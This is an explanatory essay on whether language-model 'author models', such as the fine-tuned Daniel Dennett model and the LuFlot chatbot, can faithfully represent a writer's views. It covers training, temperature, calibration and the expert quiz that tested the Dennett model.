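# Can a large language model speak on behalf of an author?

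## The question and the systems it concerns

An author model is a computer program that answers questions as a particular writer. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its builders give it a description of the writer or the writer's books, articles and interviews. A reader can then question a model of a philosopher or novelist, living or dead, and get a fluent answer within seconds. Author models are a type of "digital twin". *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) defines digital twins as duplicates of living or dead people, made from data and existing writings and intended to resemble a person's knowledge, style and behaviour.

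While building a model of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett with his cooperation, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) asked, in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, under what circumstances, and to what extent, anyone can treat its output as representative of his philosophical views. They said they had no answer yet. They also hoped to use the model as a thinking tool, for instance by asking it about issues Dennett had never explicitly addressed. These two aims are in tension, because if Dennett wrote nothing on a subject, readers have no text to check the model's answer against.

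Strasser and colleagues write of the underlying technology, "There is a problem with reliability and interpretability." Outputs can be subtly flawed or untrue, so users should not assume that any given one is acceptable. The models are also hard to interpret, because each sentence is produced from billions of numbers and no one can simply read off why. Strasser and colleagues concluded that people should not use such models where a wrong output would be ethically questionable, and should check every output against the author's original work. That limits suitable users to a rather small group of people who already know the author well. Even the researchers found the model useful, since its outputs sometimes reminded them of relevant parts of Dennett's work that had not come to mind.

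Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, considers the risk that readers will rely too heavily on these models. Strasser argues that language models capture how people use words, and only indirectly how the world is. Much of their output is true because much of what people write is true, but its accuracy remains partly a matter of chance, and asking the same question twice can produce contradictory answers. Readers can't recognize a bad answer by its tone, so those without expertise may assume that everything from a model built on an author's work reflects the author's actual views. This risk grows as models improve, because the clumsy mistakes that used to put readers on their guard become rarer.

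In that chapter, Strasser expected the chatbots in search engines to go offline soon, which did not happen. This does not affect the argument about over-reliance, though that argument describes what readers might do and does not measure how many do it. Strasser also made the sharper charge that digital replicas which begin to speak on behalf of a person could be counterfeits of that person. Following a remark of Dennett's, the chapter explains that the counterfeiting consists of passing off a model's output as a quotation or paraphrase of a real person's position. On that reading, a clearly labelled model is not a counterfeit, even if its answers are bad.

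### Tokens, temperature and training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. During training, a program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. To write an answer, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The Dennett project built on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on nearly 500 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

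A setting called temperature affects how the software picks the next word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after the words "Free will is" a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "real", 0.3 to "illusory" and 0.1 to "impossible". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and close to zero the software picks "real" almost every time. A low temperature therefore makes the answers more consistent, but they may not match the author's and can be dull. When Strasser and colleagues lowered the temperature from OpenAI's default of 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.25, they seemed to get more evasive replies, such as ones beginning "There is no easy answer to this question".

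After this first training, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of better and worse answers, until it follows instructions and replies like a helpful assistant. Anyone who builds an author model on a commercial chatbot today starts with that assistant's habits of politeness and balance, which matters if the author was neither polite nor balanced.

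### Three ways to build an author model

The easiest way is to write a prompt, the text that a model receives before it begins to answer. A typical prompt in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) opens with "You are the author of" and the title of a novel, then supplies a persona, a biographical background and a personality profile. The model then receives the opening chapters and an instruction to continue the narration in the style of the novel. The model's parameters do not change. Any information about the writer that is not in the prompt comes from the model's original training, which will have included a great deal about Jane Austen and perhaps nothing about a poet with two small-press collections. Prompts also have a maximum length. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, while current models can handle whole books.

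Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The builders continue training an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text, here the author's corpus, usually in several passes. The Dennett model is the best-known case, and its makers used four passes, the standard recommendation at the time. With too many passes, a model can fit the corpus so closely that it loses its earlier flexibility. Fine-tuning can bring a model's wording and habits of argument closer to the author's, but it doesn't link the sentences in an answer to pages in a book. Strasser and colleagues foresaw that a model of a philosopher may present other people's positions as the philosopher's own, because philosophers spend many pages setting out positions they don't hold.

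In the third method, retrieval, the author's texts stay outside the model in a searchable library. Software splits them into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages that best match it and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. LuFlot, a chatbot built on the works of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Yale, uses this method. Nicolas Gertler, then a first-year student at Yale, and Rithvik Sabnekar, a high-school student in Texas, made it in 2024. The Blog of the APA's *LuFlot* (2024) introduces the bot as "trained on Floridi's body of work", which suggests fine-tuning. In the interview that follows, however, Floridi says that the bot runs on GPT-4, with retrieval added so that it could connect its answers to the writings and quote from them directly.

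The difference matters in practice because LuFlot can give citations that a reader can look up. However, retrieval does not stop the model from making things up. When a journalist friend of Floridi's tested what the bot would produce about him, it attributed to them both an article they had never written.

Builders often combine methods. *TAMUSA-Chat* (2026) describes a university chatbot that combines fine-tuning with retrieval, so its answers can draw on both what the model learned in training and pages retrieved for the question. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system for simulating individual scientists, combines retrieval with an elaborate prompt. It searches a scientist's papers by meaning and by exact keyword, because searching by meaning often misses technical names and acronyms. It also loads a profile of the scientist's concepts and way of reasoning before every answer.

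*MirrorMind* also accounts for time, which a plain library of passages does not. Floridi remarked of LuFlot that "For the bot, all my writings are 'now.'" Floridi liked this because it brought out links between texts written decades apart. But it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what Floridi thinks today, because a view given up twenty years ago can have the same weight in an answer as one from last year. *MirrorMind* adds summaries of how a scientist's thinking changed from period to period, and uses them to identify which period a question concerns before searching for passages.

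### Four senses of speaking for an author

People mean different things when they say that a model "speaks for" an author. They may mean that it quotes the author, imitates the author's style, predicts what the author would say, or speaks with the author's authority.

Clara Voss is an essayist who writes short, sarcastic sentences. In 1998 she argued that cities should clear private cars from their centres, because parked cars fill the space where people could sit and talk. She has published nothing on driverless taxis. A reader now asks several language models meant to speak on her behalf whether a city should let these taxis into its centre.

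One model quotes the key sentence of the 1998 essay word for word, with the page number. The quotation is accurate but misleading, because readers will conclude that Voss wants the taxis kept out, when her complaint was about parking. A second model writes, "A car with nobody in it is still a car. Send it home." Her regular readers would be sure she wrote it, but it is the opposite of her opinion. When a friend asks her, she says she would let the taxis in as long as they never park.

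A third model correctly predicts that Voss would probably accept driverless taxis, provided they do not occupy kerb space, but it writes this in poor prose that neither quotes her nor resembles her style. Suppose the city council prints the sentence in a leaflet as a statement by Clara Voss in support of its taxi scheme. She agrees with every word but can still object, because she made no statement and may have had good reasons to stay out of the campaign. If she had instead appointed an agent to speak for her, and the agent had mistakenly told the council that she was against the taxis, the council could fairly have treated this as her position until she corrected it. A model has authority to speak for an author only if the author grants it, however accurate the model is.

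The 2022 question of whether a model's output can represent Dennett's views is mainly about predicting what he would say. Strasser's charge of counterfeiting concerns false quotation and borrowed authority. Much confusion arises when people use evidence that a model speaks for an author in one sense to show that it does so in another, most often by treating a convincing style as evidence that the model has the author's opinion right.

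Strasser and colleagues noticed a complication with prediction, which is that authors and experts on their work may disagree about what the authors would say. A model could therefore satisfy every expert and still be wrong about what the author would say. We can ask a living author, but only experts can judge predictions about a dead one, and they may all share the same mistake.

LuFlot shows how easily one system can shift between different senses of speaking for an author. *Say Hello to this Philosopher's ExTRA* (2024), a post written when the bot appeared, describes it as answering questions about what Floridi says in his works and extrapolating to what he might think about topics they do not cover. A citation can settle whether an answer about his works is right, but for an extrapolation it can at most identify the starting point.

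### Answering about a book and answering as its author

Many readers can now question a chatbot within the book they are reading. Amazon's Kindle has offered "Ask this Book" on some devices since December 2025. The reader highlights a passage or types a question, and a chatbot explains. Amazon told the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, that the feature uses the book's content only as a prompt, does not train the model on it, and is an extension of Kindle's existing search function. Channels Television's *New AI Tools Let Readers Talk To Books* (2026) lists many similar products. The French start-up My Smart Book and the platform Sinai.ai confine their chatbots to the text of the book, while Google's Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, works on documents that users upload. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, has "Ask a Question", which takes queries about a character, a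 plot point or a historical reference. *Audible Harnesses AI to Expand Features for Listeners* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the company scheduled a broader release from December 2026.

These tools answer questions about a book, which is a narrower task than answering as its author. The book is fixed, and a reader can check an answer about its plot against the text. An author's opinions extend beyond any one book and may have changed since it was published. Restricting a chatbot to the text limits its sources, but the model still generates the explanation and can misinterpret the passage.

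Marketing tends to blur the difference between speaking as an author and answering questions about a book. The headline of TechRadar's *Audible's new AI "Ask a Question" feature lets you interrupt Jane Austen* suggests a conversation with the novelist, but the article describes an "AI expert" that takes questions about *Pride and Prejudice*. Audible has also added "Interactive Stories", which fit neither description. Cox (2026), in *Audible Announces Launch of New Features to Bring Listeners Into the Story*, says they let listeners hold a spoken conversation with characters from *Dracula*. A character's replies don't commit Bram Stoker to any view, just as the Count's lines in the novel don't.

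Google's Portraits, an experiment that began in June 2025, answers as an author. Its first subject was Kim Scott, who wrote the management book *Radical Candor* and took part willingly. Google's Gemini model generates each response, drawing on Scott's content, and an illustrated avatar speaks it in her voice (Kumar, 2025). On the website of Scott's company, Radical Candor, the invitation to readers begins "I want to talk with you!!" and then asks them to chat with her Portrait. Other companies have put writers' names to machine-generated advice on looser terms, as Grammarly did with its Expert Review.

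## How next-token prediction turns a corpus into an answer

An author model has fidelity when its answers match what the author endorses, meaning what the author accepts as their own view at the time. Developers train language models to predict the next token. That task doesn't refer to anyone's views, so fidelity must either emerge from prediction or come from something the builders add.

### The training objective

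A model that gives probabilities for the next token also gives a probability for any longer text. As *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the probability of a whole string follows from the conditional probabilities of its tokens. For a string of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, we multiply them together:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying thousands of numbers smaller than 1 soon gives a result too small for a computer to handle, so developers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They also reverse the sign, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Training then adjusts the parameters to make this total as small as possible over all the text:

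L = −Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Each token adds a penalty, which is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. After "Free will is", the model gave "real" a probability of 0.6 and "impossible" a probability of 0.1. If the text continues with "real", the penalty is 0.51, using natural logarithms. If it continues with "impossible", the penalty is 2.30, and the training program changes the parameters to make "impossible" a little more likely next time.

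This total is a measure of cross-entropy. Ideally, as Resnik (2025) explains in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, developers would measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true probabilities of all the texts in a language. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so developers measure cross-entropy on a very large sample of real text instead. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the sample. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) calls a model "calibrated" when its probabilities match observed frequencies, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that calibration is a natural consequence of minimizing this penalty.

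### From Dennett's books to four answers

Strasser and colleagues fine-tuned the Dennett model on his own writing, keeping the next-token objective. For their first versions, they used 13 books and 185 articles, which made up about half of Dennett's publications and came to nearly 2 million words. They removed headers, titles, footnotes and references by hand, since these might make the output recognisably non-human. They also split the works into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), the limit for OpenAI's system. Each piece followed an empty prompt, so the model learned to continue Dennett's prose, and the fine-tuning data contained no questions paired with his answers. Supplying the preceding piece as context did not work appreciably better.

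Suppose that before fine-tuning, GPT-3 gave the word "user" a probability of 0.0001 after "Consciousness is a". One of Dennett's pages continues with "user-illusion", so the penalty for "user" is 9.2. After several passes through the corpus, the probability might be 0.05 and the penalty 3.0. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other continuations, such as "mystery", become less likely. The model now writes more like Dennett, though no one had to identify what he believed in order to train it.

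Before asking a question, the researchers gave the model excerpts from real interviews to show what kind of reply they wanted. Software then sampled the answers, mostly at OpenAI's default temperature. For the published answers, they used the largest GPT-3 model and a more complete corpus. They asked it four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience.

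Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. One began "I don't know. I think he would say yes", and another agreed that AI could have it but was unsure. The third said AI never could, because Dennett thinks there is no such thing as phenomenology. The fourth also said never, but added that this "doesn't mean that the robots in his book aren't conscious!"

According to Strasser and colleagues, Dennett considered "phenomenal consciousness" a misleading concept and denied that even humans have it, in some common senses of the phrase. A good answer would therefore have accepted that AI could in principle be conscious while objecting to the wording. None of the four answers did this, so a reader couldn't have found Dennett's view by majority vote. Answers to a more general question, about the current human conception of consciousness, varied just as widely. In one, Dennett would reject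 it as the wrong way of thinking, and in another he would call it "a magnificent achievement".

### The argument from prediction

A sceptic can explain these results with an argument that does not depend on the weaknesses of GPT-3:

1. Training on a corpus makes text like the text in that corpus more probable.
2. A statement can be probable in this sense even though the author does not endorse it.
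3. The training objective contains no term for endorsement. It compares predicted tokens with actual ones.
4. Therefore, nothing in the objective secures fidelity.

A model that predicts an author's prose well will often state the author's views correctly, because authors endorse most of what they assert in print, but this is not guaranteed.

The best-known defence of the idea behind the first premise is Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). Shanahan argues that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are most likely to follow our question, given the statistics of a vast body of public text. The bare model performs the same calculation to answer "Neil Armstrong", to continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", and to say that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire. To us, the first answer concerns the real world, the second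 the wording of a nursery rhyme, and the third a novel. The model also has no separate procedure for an author's opinion, which is a fact about a particular person at a particular time.

### How probable text departs from the author's view

The training objective counts every token equally, so a sentence in which Dennett summarises a position he rejects affects the model as much as one in which he states his own. The surrounding words usually make clear whose view it is, and a model can learn from them. But the pilot split the text into 750-word pieces, which could separate a long exposition from the sentence that attributed it to someone else. The risk of false attribution that worried the researchers therefore depended partly on where the text was cut.

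Topics the author never addressed present another difficulty. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models must produce certain kinds of false statements at some minimum rate, regardless of their architecture or the quality of their data. The result applies to "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody can determine from the training data. It gives no reason to expect errors about systematic facts, such as arithmetic.

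An unpublished opinion can be of either kind. Clara Voss, the imaginary essayist who objected to parked cars, never wrote about driverless taxis, but her reasons largely settle what she would think of them. Her opinion of a particular mayor might depend on a single conversation at a dinner. If so, a model couldn't infer it from her essays, however well it predicted them, but could still write a fluent paragraph about the mayor in her style. The theorem is about facts, not opinions, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that we should trust extrapolations more when they follow from reasons the author gave in print.

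The model's answers also depend on its general training, not just the author's corpus. GPT-3's original training text was roughly 190,000 times as long as the 2 million words of Dennett used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning comes last, so it has much more influence than that ratio suggests, but on topics Dennett's books don't address, the model has to draw on what other people wrote.

Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers. Shanahan imagines Boris Frump, a politician whom half the population reveres and half reviles. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a model trained only on prediction might be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude insult. If the developers then tell paid raters to favour politically neutral replies, the result may be "a well-known politician", a phrase neither side would have chosen. An author model built on such a chatbot may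 make a fierce critic of Frump sound equally mild.

Resnik describes why this process changes the model only to a limited extent. Developers collect ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original state, because without that penalty it can start producing gibberish that scores highly. Anyone building an author model therefore starts with a model that is a compromise between public text and the raters' taste.

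Post-training can also disturb calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and notes that models may become less well calibrated afterwards. We therefore can't assume that a commercial chatbot's probabilities reflect how often an author said something.

### A change of mind, with numbers

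As a simplified case, suppose an author changed their mind about a claim, affirming it in 30 early passages and denying it in 5 late ones. The model has to answer with a single token, "yes" or "no". We assume that nothing in the passages indicates their dates, and we ignore everything the model learned elsewhere.

If the model gives "yes" a probability p, its total penalty on these passages is −30 log p − 5 log(1 − p). The penalty is smallest, at 14.4, when 30/p = 5/(1 − p), which gives p = 30/35, or about 86%. A model that gave the author's current view, "no", a probability of 90% would have a penalty of 69.6, so training would move it away from the correct answer.

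A temperature of 1 keeps the ratio of "yes" to "no" at 30 to 5, while a temperature of 0.5 squares it, giving 900 to 25.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes", the former view | 86% | 97% |
| Answers "no", the current view | 14% | 3% |
| Four samples all agree | 54% | 90% |

The last row adds the chance of four yeses to the chance of four noes. Someone who tested the model by repeating the question would probably prefer the lower temperature, because the model contradicts itself much less often. But at that temperature it gives the author's current view only about 3% of the time, so its answers can be consistent without being faithful to the author.

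Raising the temperature does not solve the problem, because it narrows the gap between the two answers' probabilities without changing which is more likely. At a temperature of 2, the current view appears 29% of the time, and at higher settings it approaches 50% without reaching it.

A remedy for invented facts could also make a model more likely to state views the author has abandoned. The experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* reduced hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated, so that they concentrated probability on facts they had learned well. The claim a model learns best from an author's corpus may be one that the author repeated for thirty years and then gave up.

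If every passage instead begins with its date, the same objective rewards the model for learning that the author changed position. The model can reduce its penalty almost to zero by predicting "yes" in early passages and "no" in late ones. A user who puts the current year in the prompt should then get the author's current view. In the Dennett pilot, removing titles and references probably also removed many clues to when he wrote each passage.

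### Predicting an author by modelling their views

The example with dates illustrates the strongest reply to the sceptic, which is that accurate prediction may require a model of what the writer believes. Andreas (2022) makes this case in *Language Models as Agent Models* with a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas, a kind of turnip, are sentient. Very few people believe this, so general facts about turnips won't help much. To predict the next words well, a model needs some representation of what else a person with this belief would think.

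Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed a different set, and type O authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whom the text did not identify. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 of these articles and then generated new ones. Of the generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author.

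The network received no information about authorship, but a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A articles, the network generated A propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent authors' beliefs, and the representation affected what it generated.

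Similar evidence comes from real writing. Andreas describes a network that other researchers trained on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing this unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

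These experiments weaken the sceptical argument considerably. The third premise remains true, since the objective has no term for endorsement, but a model may still learn an author's views because those views help predict the author's words. The experiments don't show how precisely a model can do this for one person. The encyclopedia had three types of author, with thousands of articles by each type, and its authors never changed their minds. In a corpus without dates, a writer who affirmed a claim 30 times and denied it 5 times would look like an O author, who believes contradictions.

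Andreas also offers a good explanation of why the Dennett answers split. The network in the experiment was coherent within each article but not across articles. A language model starts an answer without a fixed set of beliefs, and each token it samples adds information about who is speaking that later tokens have to fit. Once the software has sampled "I think he would say yes", the rest of the answer develops that version of Dennett, but another sample from the same probabilities can start a different version.

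In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this account to current chatbots. They work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In their view, a system needs a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and training on huge amounts of text teaches it to simulate many such characters, which they call personas. Post-training then refines one of these, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to.

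Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite is encouraging for builders of author models, because it shows how much a model can infer from a narrow clue. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would use such names.

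A model that has learned what sort of character an author is can still get her individual opinions wrong. A model trained on sarcastic essays against cars may pick up the opinions that usually go with sarcasm and a dislike of cars. Clara Voss holds only some of these opinions, and errors are hardest for a reader to notice where she disagrees with people who otherwise write like her. To get those disagreements right, a model needs evidence about Voss herself.

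The persona account may also be incomplete. Anthropic is confident that it explains an important part of how assistants behave, but is unsure whether post-training gives them goals beyond producing plausible text, or whether the account will still apply as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. If future assistants are less like simulated characters, they may not imitate authors the way earlier models did.

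### What other training changes

Another reply is that the sceptic describes only the first stage of training. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that later stages change what a model is for. Their example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. They contrast it with WD-40, which was designed to displace water. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have reformulated it for that use, so on this account it remains a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

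This is a good argument against the word "just", but it supports fidelity only if the later training aims at fidelity. Developers train a general assistant to satisfy its users, and a user may be satisfied with an answer that Voss would reject. By the standard of Grzankowski and colleagues, a chatbot merely instructed to answer as Voss is closer to WD-40, because people use it to represent her but nobody has optimised it to do so.

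Grzankowski and colleagues cite Shanahan as a proponent of the view they reject. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that this was a misreading, and regretted writing that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction when "cast as" would have been better. Shanahan's claim concerns the bare model, and a chatbot is a larger system built around it. Talk of such systems' beliefs becomes more appropriate as they become able to look things up and act on what they find. By the same reasoning, an author model that can search the author's latest essays is better able to answer for the author than one that can only continue text, although the search helps only if the essays contain the answer.

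Training a model to reason does not necessarily remove the influence of next-token prediction. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. One task was to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same for every message, but o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens to decode the improbable ones.

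Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so these figures are of historical interest. But the direction of the errors matters for author models, because we often read authors for what few others would say. If the same tendency affects opinions, a model will be least reliable about an author's most distinctive opinions.

None of this limits language models to easy tasks. Shanahan wondered in 2024 whether a language model could ever match a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by strict logic, and whether we could trust it if it did. By 2026 language models were finding proofs for previously unsolved mathematical problems, and a computer could check some of those proofs step by step. "It only predicts words" is therefore a poor reason to expect bad answers about an author, or about anything else.

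We can trust a proof of this kind because a program can check it regardless of how the model found it. When a model states what Voss thinks about driverless taxis, the only conclusive check is to ask her. A more capable model may make much better inferences from her essays, but its ability doesn't supply evidence that the essays leave out.

### What the model is a model of

The argument from prediction therefore holds only in a narrower form. Training does not prevent a model from representing an author's views, and may even encourage it, but training does not aim at the author's endorsement. Shanahan, Resnik and the philosopher Quentin Ruyant disagree about what it does aim at, and their answers have different consequences for author models.

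According to Shanahan, a language model represents the distribution of tokens in public text, which fine-tuning skews slightly. The model may be more capable than any individual, rather than average, because it combines the writing of an enormous population and can draw on expertise in many fields. This breadth is useful in an assistant but can be a problem in a model of an author. For example, a model of a philosopher who knew little chemistry can misrepresent the philosopher by answering chemistry questions very well.

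Resnik argues that the target includes the hidden structure behind the text as well as the words. It would be shocking, Resnik writes, if models could approximate human language so well without capturing important aspects of the processes that produce it. Here Resnik agrees with Andreas. But those processes include prejudice as well as grammar, and the objective does not distinguish between them, because both are patterns in the training text. For example, working in healthcare is part of the meaning of "nurse". A nurse is also statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but we should not use this to guess who at a party is a nurse.

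Resnik's subject is social bias, but the point also applies to an author's corpus. A principle that Voss would never give up and a remark she made to please an editor can both appear in her prose, and how often each appears is a poor guide to which is the principle. Resnik acknowledges having no proof that models fail to learn such distinctions. Context could help a model learn them, as dates do in the worked example, for instance when an author writes "I have never been more certain of anything."

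Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, thinks that the makers construct the target. Before training, they filter out texts that contain blacklisted words or differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later they fine-tune the model to be helpful and inoffensive. The result is a model of "appropriate" text, by standards the makers choose. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the model helps us imagine how an exchange would go if those standards applied.

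On this account, reading an author model's output as the author's testimony is a misuse, like using a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels. We could still use the model to imagine a conversation with Dennett and look for ideas in it, as his modellers hoped to do. Ruyant adds that fictions can become real when people adopt them, as an engineer's imagined bridge does when someone builds it. Likewise, an invented sentence becomes an actual statement when a person takes responsibility for it. If Voss read a model's answer about taxis and published it under her own name, it would be her view, however the model arrived at it.

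If developers choose what counts as appropriate, they could choose the author's approval as the standard. Voss could rate several thousand answers, and developers could train a model to produce the kind she accepts. The sceptic's third premise would then be false of that model, because its objective would include her endorsement, at least indirectly. The model could still make errors, because developers would be using a second model's predictions of her ratings, and she would have to rate new answers on any subject where she changed her mind. If the author has died, nobody can supply the ratings.

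## The experiment with a model of Daniel Dennett

Dennett was alive and willing to help when his modellers tested their model, so they could compare its answers with his own. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) showed people five answers to each philosophical question, one by Dennett and four by the model, and asked them to pick out Dennett's. Experts on his work chose correctly about half the time, a surprising result for a 2022 system. But the test measured what experts find plausible, and on the question that misled them most, it isn't clear that the model got Dennett's view wrong.

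Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* describes the group's earlier trials, in which they trained GPT-3 on Immanuel Kant's writing and had it write posts in the style of Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. Strasser told Vice that Dennett appealed to them partly because he was alive and they could ask him what he thought of the generated answers. Matthew Crosby, who helped build the model and run the quiz, left after changing careers, and Schwitzgebel's son David joined to write up the results.

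### How the quiz worked

In March 2022 the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, about three million tokens, in four passes. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God, free will and whether dogs feel pain, and he wrote sincere answers of about a paragraph each. They then gave the model the same questions, formatted as an interview that stopped where Dennett's reply should begin.

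Schwitzgebel (2022) explains in *Results*, a blog post from that July, how the researchers chose the model's answers. Judges might have recognized the model's answers by their length, so the researchers cut each one to about the length of Dennett's. If Dennett had used 60 words, they cut the model's text at the first full stop after it reached 55. They discarded any output that ended before that point, and any that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which could have revealed that a machine wrote it. They kept the first four outputs that passed, regardless of quality, and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

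These rules excluded about a third of the model's outputs. The researchers didn't select outputs for cleverness, so they can fairly say they did not cherry-pick. But someone using the model directly would also have seen the discarded third, including replies that stopped short.

Schwitzgebel later found that three of the 40 model answers broke the length rule. One about robots was too long, one about the philosopher David Chalmers was two words too short, and one about the self had an extra sentence. The three questions were the hardest, the second-easiest and the third-easiest for the experts, so leaving them out would hardly change the average.

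### Who could pick out Dennett

Three groups took the quiz. The first were experts whom Dennett and Strasser nominated, the second were people who followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog, and the third were college graduates whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Prolific participants answered only five questions and earned an extra dollar if they got at least three right.

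| Judges | Number | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% |
| Random guessing | | | 20% |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right. None of them got all ten right, and only one got nine. The share of experts who were right ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the question.

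The 51% is easy to misread because the experts were choosing among five answers, one from Dennett and four from the model. The model's answers together received 49% of the choices, or about 12% each, so the experts chose Dennett's answer roughly four times as often as a typical answer from the model. If that preference held between just two answers, they would choose Dennett's about 81% of the time (51 ÷ (51 + 12.25) ≈ 0.81). So the experts could see a difference, but they often failed because at least one of the model's four answers was good enough to pass for Dennett's.

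The difficulty of the test depends on the quality of the model's answers as well as their number. A reader of the results post suggested that the experts might have done barely better than chance if someone had first picked out the best quarter of the model's answers. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would have dropped, but doubted that they would have fallen to chance.

The experts and blog readers also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("exactly"). Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the experts gave Dennett's answers an average of 3.73 and the model's 2.34, compared with preliminary figures of 3.5 and 2.3 in the July post. On this measure the experts saw a clear gap, and they found the typical model answer only a little like Dennett. But they also rated Dennett's own sincere answers well below 5, because they were comparing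 each answer with their idea of Dennett, which he didn't always fit.

The blog readers' background may explain why they did nearly as well as the experts. Of those who took the quiz, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The researchers assumed that most of the Prolific participants had never heard of Dennett, and told them only that one answer came from "a well known philosopher". Their 24% is therefore evidence about whether the model's prose could pass for a philosopher's, but not about whether it got Dennett's opinions right.

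Some readers looked for clues that had little to do with Dennett's opinions. One noticed that Dennett used first names for people he knew, while the model used surnames. Another, who knew GPT-3's habits better than Dennett's work, mistook one of Dennett's jokes for a "GPT swerve", an abrupt change of subject typical of the model. A third recognised Dennett by the same kind of joke. A score on this quiz therefore reflects the judge's knowledge of language models as well as of Dennett.

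### Was the model copying?

Audiences at early presentations objected that four passes through the corpus might have made the model repeat Dennett's sentences, in which case the experts would have been mistaking his old sentences for new answers. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports two checks for such repetition.

To check whether the model had copied its answers from Dennett's texts, the researchers ran them through Turnitin, a program universities use to detect plagiarism, with the fine-tuning texts added to its database. Turnitin found an overall similarity of 5%, and anything below 10 to 15% is ordinary for honest work. It matched none of the passages to the Dennett texts. Since Turnitin's method is secret, the researchers also searched for identical strings of words. They found five strings of seven or more words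 in both the answers and the fine-tuning texts, and another sixteen of six words. Most were stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a", and a few contained book titles.

This is good evidence against copying. A reader suggested also measuring how much Dennett's own ten answers overlapped with his earlier work. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether the model's answers repeated his earlier work more or less than his own answers did.

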